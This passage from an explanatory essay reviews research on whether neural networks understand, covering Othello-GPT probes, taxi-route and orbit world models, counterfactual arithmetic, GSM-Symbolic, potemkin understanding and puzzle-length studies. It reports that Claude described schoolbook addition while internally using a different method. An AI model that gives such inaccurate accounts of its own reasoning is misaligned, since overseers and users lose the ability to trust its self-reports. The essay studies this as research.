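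Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a linear probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier probes had classified discs as black or white. The new probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in a game would get 61.8%. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

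The discovery also made editing simpler. Adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average error of 0.10, about the same as the older, more complicated procedure. Erasing a disc gave an average error of 0.02. A linear probe has little capacity to compute anything itself, so these results largely answer the sceptic's climate-model objection.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later repeated the work in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled boards. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a blog post, reports that a network for six-by-six Othello predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time and that linear probes can read the board from its activations.

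### One method or many small rules

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board, but not how it works out the board from the moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't replay the game and update the position after every move, as a person would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers to process them.

On a deflationary reading, the network instead adds up the outputs of many local rules, none of which resembles the rules of Othello. Beckmann and Queloz describe evidence for this found by researchers who analysed the network in 2024. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are already full. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This rule applies only to those squares, and when it is wrong, other rules have to outweigh it. Some neurons detect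 patterns that make one particular move legal. Others, called "clock neurons", respond to how far the game has gone and favour moves that are more often legal at that stage, such as those on the edge of the board late in a game.

Two other findings fit this reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer version of the network, which cannot do a long calculation. Nanda's team found that from about the thirtieth move, the full network often works out the legal moves before it has finished computing the board. By then there are fewer empty squares, and more of them are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz interpret this as the network relying less on the board towards the end. Yet when Nanda's team edited the board in 1,000 endgames, the predictions still changed as expected, with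 an average error of 0.112. The network probably uses both the board and simpler cues at once.

If the deflationary reading is right, Othello-GPT still represents the board and uses it to choose moves. But it may lack a compact method for working the board out, which affects how far anyone should trust it in unusual positions. Unlike column addition, which works for any digits, a collection of rules about particular squares works only in positions covered by the rules the model learned in training. The impossible boards in Li's experiment are a weaker test of this than they seem, because each differed by only one square from a position in a normal game. In less tidy domains, networks have predicted taxi routes and planetary orbits well without learning the right map or law.

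### How a large language model adds

Researchers have since used similar methods to study language models in public use, including how they do arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the company's model Claude. In one, researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59.

The researchers found that Claude used several computations in parallel. In Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one estimated the total at about 92, another indicated that it ended in 5, and another that it ended in 95. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached this answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

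This is most likely because Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add separately, by predicting the answers. Its explanation resembled what a person would write but did not accurately describe what had happened inside it, so asking a model how it works is not a substitute for examining it. An observer who searched Claude only for the steps taught in school might also wrongly conclude that it had no method and was just recalling the answer.

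Other teams have found that large models use several frequencies when they add, somewhat like the network trained on sums modulo 113. Researchers have also traced parts of how large models plan a poem or reach a medical diagnosis. But such work usually explains a model's behaviour on particular prompts, and specialists still dispute how reliably the main tools identify the features a model actually uses. In 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described delayed generalisation in small networks as the setting where researchers had most fully shown how to follow a mechanism as it forms.

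### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Most philosophers who write about understanding agree that it involves seeing how things are connected. Beckmann and Queloz start from this idea and distinguish three tiers of understanding, according to what a network connects.

Conceptual understanding requires a single internal feature that unites the many ways one thing can appear. The feature must respond specifically to that thing and affect the output. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

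The second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, requires a network to connect features into facts. Some facts are fixed, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and a network can store them in its weights. Others change, so the network has to update them. Othello-GPT updates its record of the board with every move, so Beckmann and Queloz count it as a clear case of this tier. They warn against reading too much into it, because the board has only 64 squares, all visible to the players, whereas the wider world is noisy and open-ended.

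Principled understanding, the highest tier, requires a compact procedure that generates the facts, so that the network no longer needs to store each one. The network that adds modulo 113 meets this standard, and it is an unusually clear example because of how it discarded its stored answers. Its method stops developing when training ends, which Beckmann and Queloz compare to what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, the use of skills already learned. On the deflationary reading, Othello-GPT does not reach this tier, because its many local rules are not a compact procedure for producing the board.

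Claude's addition is harder to classify because its routes are more general than a list of stored totals but less tidy than a single principle. Beckmann and Queloz think this is typical of large models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who removed the parts of a model that matter for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text word for word but kept most of its ability to reason logically, which suggests that the same network contains both memorised material and more general methods.

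This makes it hard to judge a model's reliability from a good mechanism found inside it. Beckmann and Queloz describe work on syllogisms in which researchers identified a circuit in a language model that handled logical form correctly. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as "All vegetations are institutions", because other mechanisms responded to the content and outweighed the circuit.

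## Taxi routes and planetary orbits predicted without the right map or law

Researchers can also test a network without examining its internals, by checking whether its answers are consistent with each other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using transformers that gave driving directions in Manhattan. Almost every direction was legal, but together the directions implied a street map that could not exist.

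The team used a map with 4,580 intersections and the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014. Each training example listed an origin, a destination and the compass directions between them, such as north, east, east. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. A second trained on 31 million routes that were shortest after the team added imaginary traffic. A third trained on 91 million random walks between intersections.

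The team then asked the networks for routes between pairs of corners that had not appeared together in training. All three gave a legal route at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every individual turn was also legal, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

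### Two tests on a four-street grid

Imagine a town with four two-way streets, two running east–west and two running north–south. They cross at four corners, and a driver starts at the south-west one.

The routes "north, east" and "east, north" both end at the north-east corner. From there the driver can go south or west, however she arrived, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. If it allows "south, west" after only one of them, it fails the same-state test.

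The different-state test uses routes that end at different corners. "North" leads to the north-west corner, where the legal moves are east and south. "East" leads to the south-east corner, where they are north and west. Suppose a network permits north and east after the first route, but only west after the second. East and south are legal at the first corner but not at the second. Of these two moves, the network permits only east after the first route, so its recall is 50%. The network permits north and east after the first route but not after the second, and only east is legal at the first corner, so its precision is also 50%.

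Many Manhattan intersections allow the same next turn and differ only in the longer sequences of moves that can follow, so the tests used sequences. A move counted as permitted if the network gave it a probability above 1%.

| Training routes | Same-state test | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
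| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| (A perfect map) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same-state test is harsh because the team sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single mismatch as failure. If mismatches were independent, a network that got only one continuation in 44 wrong would fail half the time, as the random-walk network did. When the team lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 79% on the same-state test, with precision of 100% and recall of 97%. The two networks trained on shortest routes did badly on the different-state test at every threshold, so their poor results are harder to attribute to the test design.

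Vafa's team found a similar gap in GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. It solved all their three-person seating puzzles, but scored only 21% on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues the same way when they allowed the same arrangements.

### An impossible map and a forced turn

To see what map the directions implied, Vafa and colleagues collected each network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of corners and drew the streets that the routes required, adding a false street only when a move fitted no real one. The random-walk network's map still contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

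The next test forced the networks off their planned routes, as unusual anatomy might force a surgeon off hers. At each move, with a fixed probability, the team replaced the network's choice with a randomly chosen legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination. These are the shares of trips that were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
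| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall to 69% suggests that one forced turn was usually enough to ruin a trip. Shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a forced turn at each move, roughly a third of trips would include at least one, and about a third of trips failed. Live Science's *Large language models not fit for real-world use, scientists warn* quotes Vafa describing the test as closing 1% of the streets, but the test changed moves and closed no streets.

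A shortest route contains no wrong turns, so the first network had no examples of how a trip continues after one. Adding traffic gave the second network ten times as many routes, but these were all sensible too, and it handled forced turns no better. Random walks include loops and doubling back, so a list of moves with a forced turn still resembled the third network's training data. The third network also had the most data, but the second network was just as large and had plenty of data, so the variety of routes seems to be the better explanation. The two Othello networks showed the same contrast. When one move in ten was replaced, the network trained on random games still produced legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the one trained on championship games.

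This is a difficulty for imitation training because better experts make fewer mistakes, so a policy can learn less from their demonstrations about how to recover from one.

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a language model that navigated by road. The study forced the model onto a different road at a critical point in 10,000 trips that the model had previously got right. The model then picked a passable road at the first attempt only 11.85% of the time, although it scored 62.7% on the study's other measure.

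### Does a wrong map mean no map?

Vafa thinks the taxi networks had no real conception of Manhattan. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he compares the result to getting one map after a right turn and a completely different one after a left turn.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026) disputes this for the random-walk network. It reports finding a "highly faithful internal map" of the intersections and the streets between them, and its interventions on the network's activity indicate that the network uses this map to navigate. It argues that a network can learn a map without navigating reliably with it. This seems plausible because the 2024 reconstruction turned wrong moves into false streets, so it couldn't distinguish a network with a wrong map from one with a good map that sometimes lost track of its position. The comparison with random errors shows that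 the network's mistakes weren't random, but losing track of its position could also produce non-random mistakes.

The new finding fits the detour results, since only the random-walk network coped with detours. It doesn't strengthen the case that the other two understood Manhattan, but "no understanding" still seems too strong for them. A linear probe could read the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time, and the shortest-route network had trained on only about 14% of the possible pairs of corners, so it could not simply have memorized the rest. However, any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so many "unseen" trips may have been part of longer ones in the training data. On Freeborn's graded definition, these networks had a partial understanding of Manhattan, which was enough for ordinary trips but not for trips with a wrong turn.

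Training models to predict several moves ahead instead of one may also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tried this on the shortest-route data. Scores on the same-state test rose, but precision on the different-state test fell slightly. A further change to the training raised the same-state scores again without this drop in precision.

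### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

F = G*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits had made the same advance.

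The model was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, using the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. When predicting one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet hasn't moved.

To find out what lay behind these predictions, the team developed a test called an inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes in the previous section, it doesn't read a network's internal activity. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill in missing information in one way rather than another, and the test looks for it by giving the network new tasks with very few examples. On the four-street grid, it would work like this:

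1. Choose the state that the network should be tracking, in this case the driver's corner.
2. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that state. For example, toss a coin for each corner to label it 0 or 1.
3. For each task, fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on a few labelled routes.
4. Ask the copies to label other routes. Each copy should give "north, east" and "east, north" the same label, because they end at the same corner. Across all the tasks, routes to different corners should often get different labels.

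For orbits, the state was the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The team built 100 tasks with 100 examples each and compared the fine-tuned copies with an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for those in similar states. Transformers also did poorly on a much easier problem, in which a marker moves left and right along five positions. All their moves were legal, but they scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

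Vafa and colleagues then tested the transformer on gravity directly. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and its other predictions were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems and searched for a formula that fit its predictions, a method called symbolic regression. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out the sun's mass and its distance from the planet. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

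The team concluded that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler reading is that its predictions followed no simple law. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and this search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses, so it was bound to produce odd formulas when nothing simple fitted. Under either reading, the transformer had not carried Newton's law over to the new task.

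In a smaller test, the team gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of the forces on it, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining forces poorly, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a poor result afterwards doesn't show what the network had learned before. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from its activity. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network's processing had made the force easier to read.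 After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's own predictions and the true force was 0.05.

They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance but not its record of mass. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism applies better to the test on our solar system, which has only one sun, than to the test on 9,000 systems, where the stars' masses varied tenfold.

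Unlike Li's team with the Othello board, Internò and colleagues did not edit the network's internal representation of force to check that its predictions depended on it. Their result also gives little reassurance to anyone who plans to fine-tune a network for a new task, because the network can't use knowledge it loses during fine-tuning.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the original experiment presented positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together. They found that the original transformer had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. A network can't reliably work out a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distance well.

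They therefore trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, using continuous coordinates with some noise added to make the predictions stable. What the networks learned depended on how much of the past they could see. With the last 100 positions available, a network learned something like Kepler's account of orbits. A linear probe could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, a network learned something like Newton's account, and the probe could read the force (R² of about 0.999) better than the ellipse.

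So a transformer can learn Newton's law from orbits if its designers set it up suitably. This doesn't contradict Vafa, who says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that his team asked only whether models had made the leap so far, not whether they could.

Newton's law may not have been the right thing to look for. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Ziming Liu points out that people can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. The planets in the original simulation didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network could predict all of them without representing force. In Liu's experiments, networks learned about ellipses when they were given more of the past, and those networks also made more accurate predictions.

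The difference would matter if a collision knocked a planet off course. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one. A network that works from the last two positions could predict the new orbit correctly as soon as it had seen two positions after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that learn forces would do better in unfamiliar conditions like these, but they did not test this.

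## Language models on altered and unseen problems

Vafa's team knew exactly which taxi routes its networks had trained on, but outsiders rarely know what is in the trillions of words used to train a large language model. A correct answer to a well-known problem may therefore be copied from the training text. Researchers have tried to rule this out by altering familiar problems, checking whether models can use concepts that they can define, and making puzzles longer. The best-known of these studies date from 2023 to 2025 and tested models that developers have since replaced, but people still argue over what such tests prove.

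### Addition in base 9

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 10 means one nine and no units. In base 9, 47 + 38 is 86, rather than 85 as in base 10. The units add up to fifteen, which is one nine and six units, so we write 6 and carry 1. This is still column addition, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands addition should be able to adjust, but someone who has only memorised totals will keep answering 85.

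In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) use the term "counterfactual task" for a familiar task with one of its usual rules changed. They gave GPT-4 1,000 two-digit addition problems in each of five bases and told it to think step by step. To check that it had understood which base to use, they also asked it what number follows a given one in each base (in base 9, 20 follows 18).

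| Base | Next number correct | Sums correct | Sums correct after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, so misreading the instruction can explain only some of its errors. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. A general method of addition shouldn't depend on how often people write in a base, so this difference looks like an effect of the training text. The drop from base 10 to base 9 was more extreme in an early version of Claude, which got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9 without step-by-step working.

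But after sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4%. The examples gave the answers to very few of the 5,184 possible sums of this kind, so GPT-4 was not just reciting base-10 totals and probably had some procedure that it could adapt. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

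Scores fell on the study's other tasks too. GPT-4 was 88% accurate at judging whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the testers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. It could still identify where the swapped pieces started.

Wu and colleagues accept that it is difficult to rule out that the altered tasks may be harder, since base 11 has an extra digit to handle and totals in base 9 tend to be longer. They think people would also slow down but would solve them with enough time. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern across bases, because base 16 has six more digits than base 10, yet GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 9.

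### School maths with new numbers and a stray detail

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school maths problems that developers long used to compare models. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Every version of a problem takes the same steps to solve, so comparing a model's results across versions is the kind of stability test that Freeborn's definition requires.

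The team then added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
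|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to GPT-4o's score but more to those of the small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems were in the training data. This part of the evidence is weak, because a model that gets 87% of such problems right in the long run could easily score anywhere from 80 to 94 on a particular set of 100. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that the drops in score are not statistically significant after accounting for this variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this conclusion follows from their critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

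That objection can't explain the much larger falls caused by the irrelevant detail. Almost every number in a school maths problem matters, so using all of them is a good shortcut, but it fails when a problem includes an irrelevant number. The team also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Several models did no better, although some of the weaker ones improved a good deal.

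People, too, expect the details in a problem to matter. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why it was mentioned. Other mistakes are harder to excuse, such as when o1-preview was given today's prices, told that they were 10% lower last year, and took 10% off before working out what a customer should pay now. The study has no scores from schoolchildren, so it doesn't show how much of the fall in scores comes from badly posed problems.

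The two o1 models were early reasoning models, and o1-preview had the smallest performance drop of the five. So even in 2024, the size of the weakness depended heavily on the model.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Teachers can't check everything a student knows, so they set a few questions and infer the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A good definition therefore suggests that the person can use the concept.

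They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that takes an example or a statement about the concept, *x*, and gives 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Call the correct interpretation *f*\*. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept, but a model might answer them all correctly and still misinterpret the concept in other cases. This is called potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the lack of real ones.

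GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still misjudged 27.5% of the examples it was given, where guessing would get half wrong. (The paper reports this figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) The models also failed 40% of the time when producing their own examples, and 40% of the time when editing one.

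We might expect this if models learn definitions and uses separately. Textbooks and websites define these concepts many times, so a model can learn the definitions from that text alone. Similarly, Claude said it added by the schoolbook method when it had used a different one.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, though, so their study doesn't show that people would do better. A student can define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write one that doesn't scan. The researchers do point to mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also answer the objection that giving a definition is too easy a test of understanding. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, its success on later examples improved only modestly. If they are right, a high score on an exam written for people, such as a medical exam, is weaker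 evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

In another test, each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged what it had produced. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted what it had produced 32% of the time, while the rate was only about 2% for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. So a model, like many people, can be consistent about a concept and still get it wrong.

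### Longer puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. She can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move two disks, she puts the small one on the spare peg, moves the large one to its destination, and puts the small one back on top. A stack of *N* disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so under the same rules five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255.

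In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly long versions of this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but its accuracy collapsed at around seven or eight, and every model's accuracy eventually fell to near zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out.

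Claude also failed at a puzzle with a short solution, so length was not the only factor. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 moves, but Claude typically went wrong after about four. The researchers suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of this puzzle. As with the number bases, the models seem to have done better where they had more examples to imitate.

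Lawsen (2025) replied quickly to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote. The reply's most damaging point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. Their revised paper leaves those puzzles out. The failures with three pairs still count, because that version has a solution.

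Lawsen also blames the length of the answers. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for about 12 disks. He acknowledges that most of the models failed before nine, so the limit itself can't be the cause. He thinks they stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites one that wrote that it would do so. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first error came at around move 40, and shortening an answer wouldn't explain an illegal move.

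Small errors add up over a long answer, but a steady rate of slips can't explain the collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes *n* moves with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose it solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time. Then *p* is about 0.998, and it should solve the 255-move puzzle about two times in three. Claude hardly ever did, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

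Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with very high accuracy, although he admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. He concludes that the models understood the method and that the original test had measured their ability to type out a long list of moves. However, a model that only copied could also pass Lawsen's test, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen such programs in training.

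They also cite Searle's Chinese room to argue that someone can use a tool well without understanding the problem. This is an odd comparison for their results, because the man in the room follows his rulebook perfectly, while these models were given the rules and failed to follow them. The experiment mainly measured whether the models could carry out a method reliably, which is a separate ability from understanding why the method works. That reliability still matters for any system that has to perform a long sequence of steps.

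### How people learn rules

These studies mostly assume that people would do better. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), a Brown University study in the *Journal of Memory and Language*, compared models with people directly. According to The Debrief, the researchers ran four experiments in which models and people had to work out a rule from examples. In a simple task of this kind, a learner might see coloured shapes, guess which ones belong to a made-up category, and find out after each guess whether she was right. After enough examples, she may realise that the rule is "blue or triangular".

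The best existing account of how people form logical concepts, known as a probabilistic language of thought, is that they weigh up logical formulas, preferring simple ones and updating their beliefs with each example. The language models matched people's answers at least as well as this account did. They also seemed to infer different kinds of rules from those the account predicts, so they were probably not just carrying out the same procedure. The paper suggests that language models may offer a new theory of how people form these concepts.

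This is evidence that language models can learn an abstract rule from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that they learn it the way people do, because two systems can give similar answers for different reasons, and training on human writing might itself make models resemble people.

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, avoided that last problem by training 530 people and a set of transformers on the same task. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether each learner could apply a rule to new cases and whether it could recall old ones. The people and the networks responded to the changes in training examples in very similar ways. The taxi networks also differed according to the variety of their routes, so what both people and networks learn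 seems to depend a great deal on which examples they are given.

The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'* describes a study in which language models, like people, dealt with unfamiliar words more by analogy with stored examples than by applying grammatical rules. For example, someone who turned the invented adjective "blorrable" into "blorrability" might be thinking of "capability" rather than applying a general rule. So relying on remembered examples doesn't by itself show that a system lacks something people have.

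### Problems with no answer to copy

The ARC-AGI tests aim for problems that people find easy and that no training text contains, so that a model can't copy the answers. The first two versions used static puzzles, and the third uses games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of new games in which players have to explore, work out the goal and remember what they have learned. In an early preview, each game had eight to ten levels, and every level introduced something new (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025), so a player who only repeated what had worked before would soon get stuck.

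The static puzzles show a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, reports that on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of these puzzles, the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%.

A model that could only repeat answers it had seen should solve almost none of these puzzles. The test puzzles were unfamiliar, but their format had not changed since 2019 and developers could train their models on similar puzzles, so the scores don't show that models can cope with everything new.

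Unsolved mathematics problems are a stricter test, because a model has no answer to reproduce unless someone has already published a solution that everyone overlooked. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many problems that he couldn't solve. Language models have since contributed to solving some of them, though people may have supplied some of the ideas.

The models may well have recombined known techniques, as mathematicians also do. But a system that helps to combine old techniques into a proof nobody had found is doing more than reproducing its examples. The claim that language models only reproduce their examples is therefore false if it covers every model and every problem, but it may still be true of a particular model on a particular problem, as the answer of 185 kiwis suggests.

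These successes don't show that imitation alone is enough, because today's leading models have also been trained with reinforcement learning. In mathematics, a checker can often confirm a result without comparing it with a human solution, so a model can learn methods that no demonstration contained.

Today's models also spend far longer on a problem than a single pass through the network would take. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that the best systems in the 2025 competition worked in loops, proposing an answer, checking it and revising it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq scored 54% by putting Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop, at $30 per puzzle. The underlying models differ, so the loop may not explain the whole improvement, but a system that can test its own guesses depends less on having seen the answer before.

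Shojaee and colleagues provide some evidence about how much the extra training adds. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, with the same limit on the total text each could write. The models that didn't reason at length could make more attempts within that limit, and the researchers checked whether any attempt was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, a well-known set of maths problems, but the reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and on puzzles of medium length.

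One interpretation is that ordinary training already gives a model many of the methods it needs for familiar problems, and that reasoning training helps more with unfamiliar ones. But comparing reasoning models with ordinary chatbots doesn't test imitation alone, because developers commonly use some reinforcement learning on ordinary chatbots too. A better experiment would give a model trained only to predict text the same time and checking loop as a reasoning model, then test both on problems that nobody has solved.

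## Driving and household robots that copy the wrong cue

A driving policy's mistakes can affect its later decisions, unlike a language model's mistakes on separate puzzles, because each turn of the wheel changes what the camera shows next. The policy can therefore match an expert's actions on almost every frame of a recording and still fail soon after it takes control.

### Braking because the brake light is on

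*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two driving policies trained on the same demonstrations. One receives images that show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

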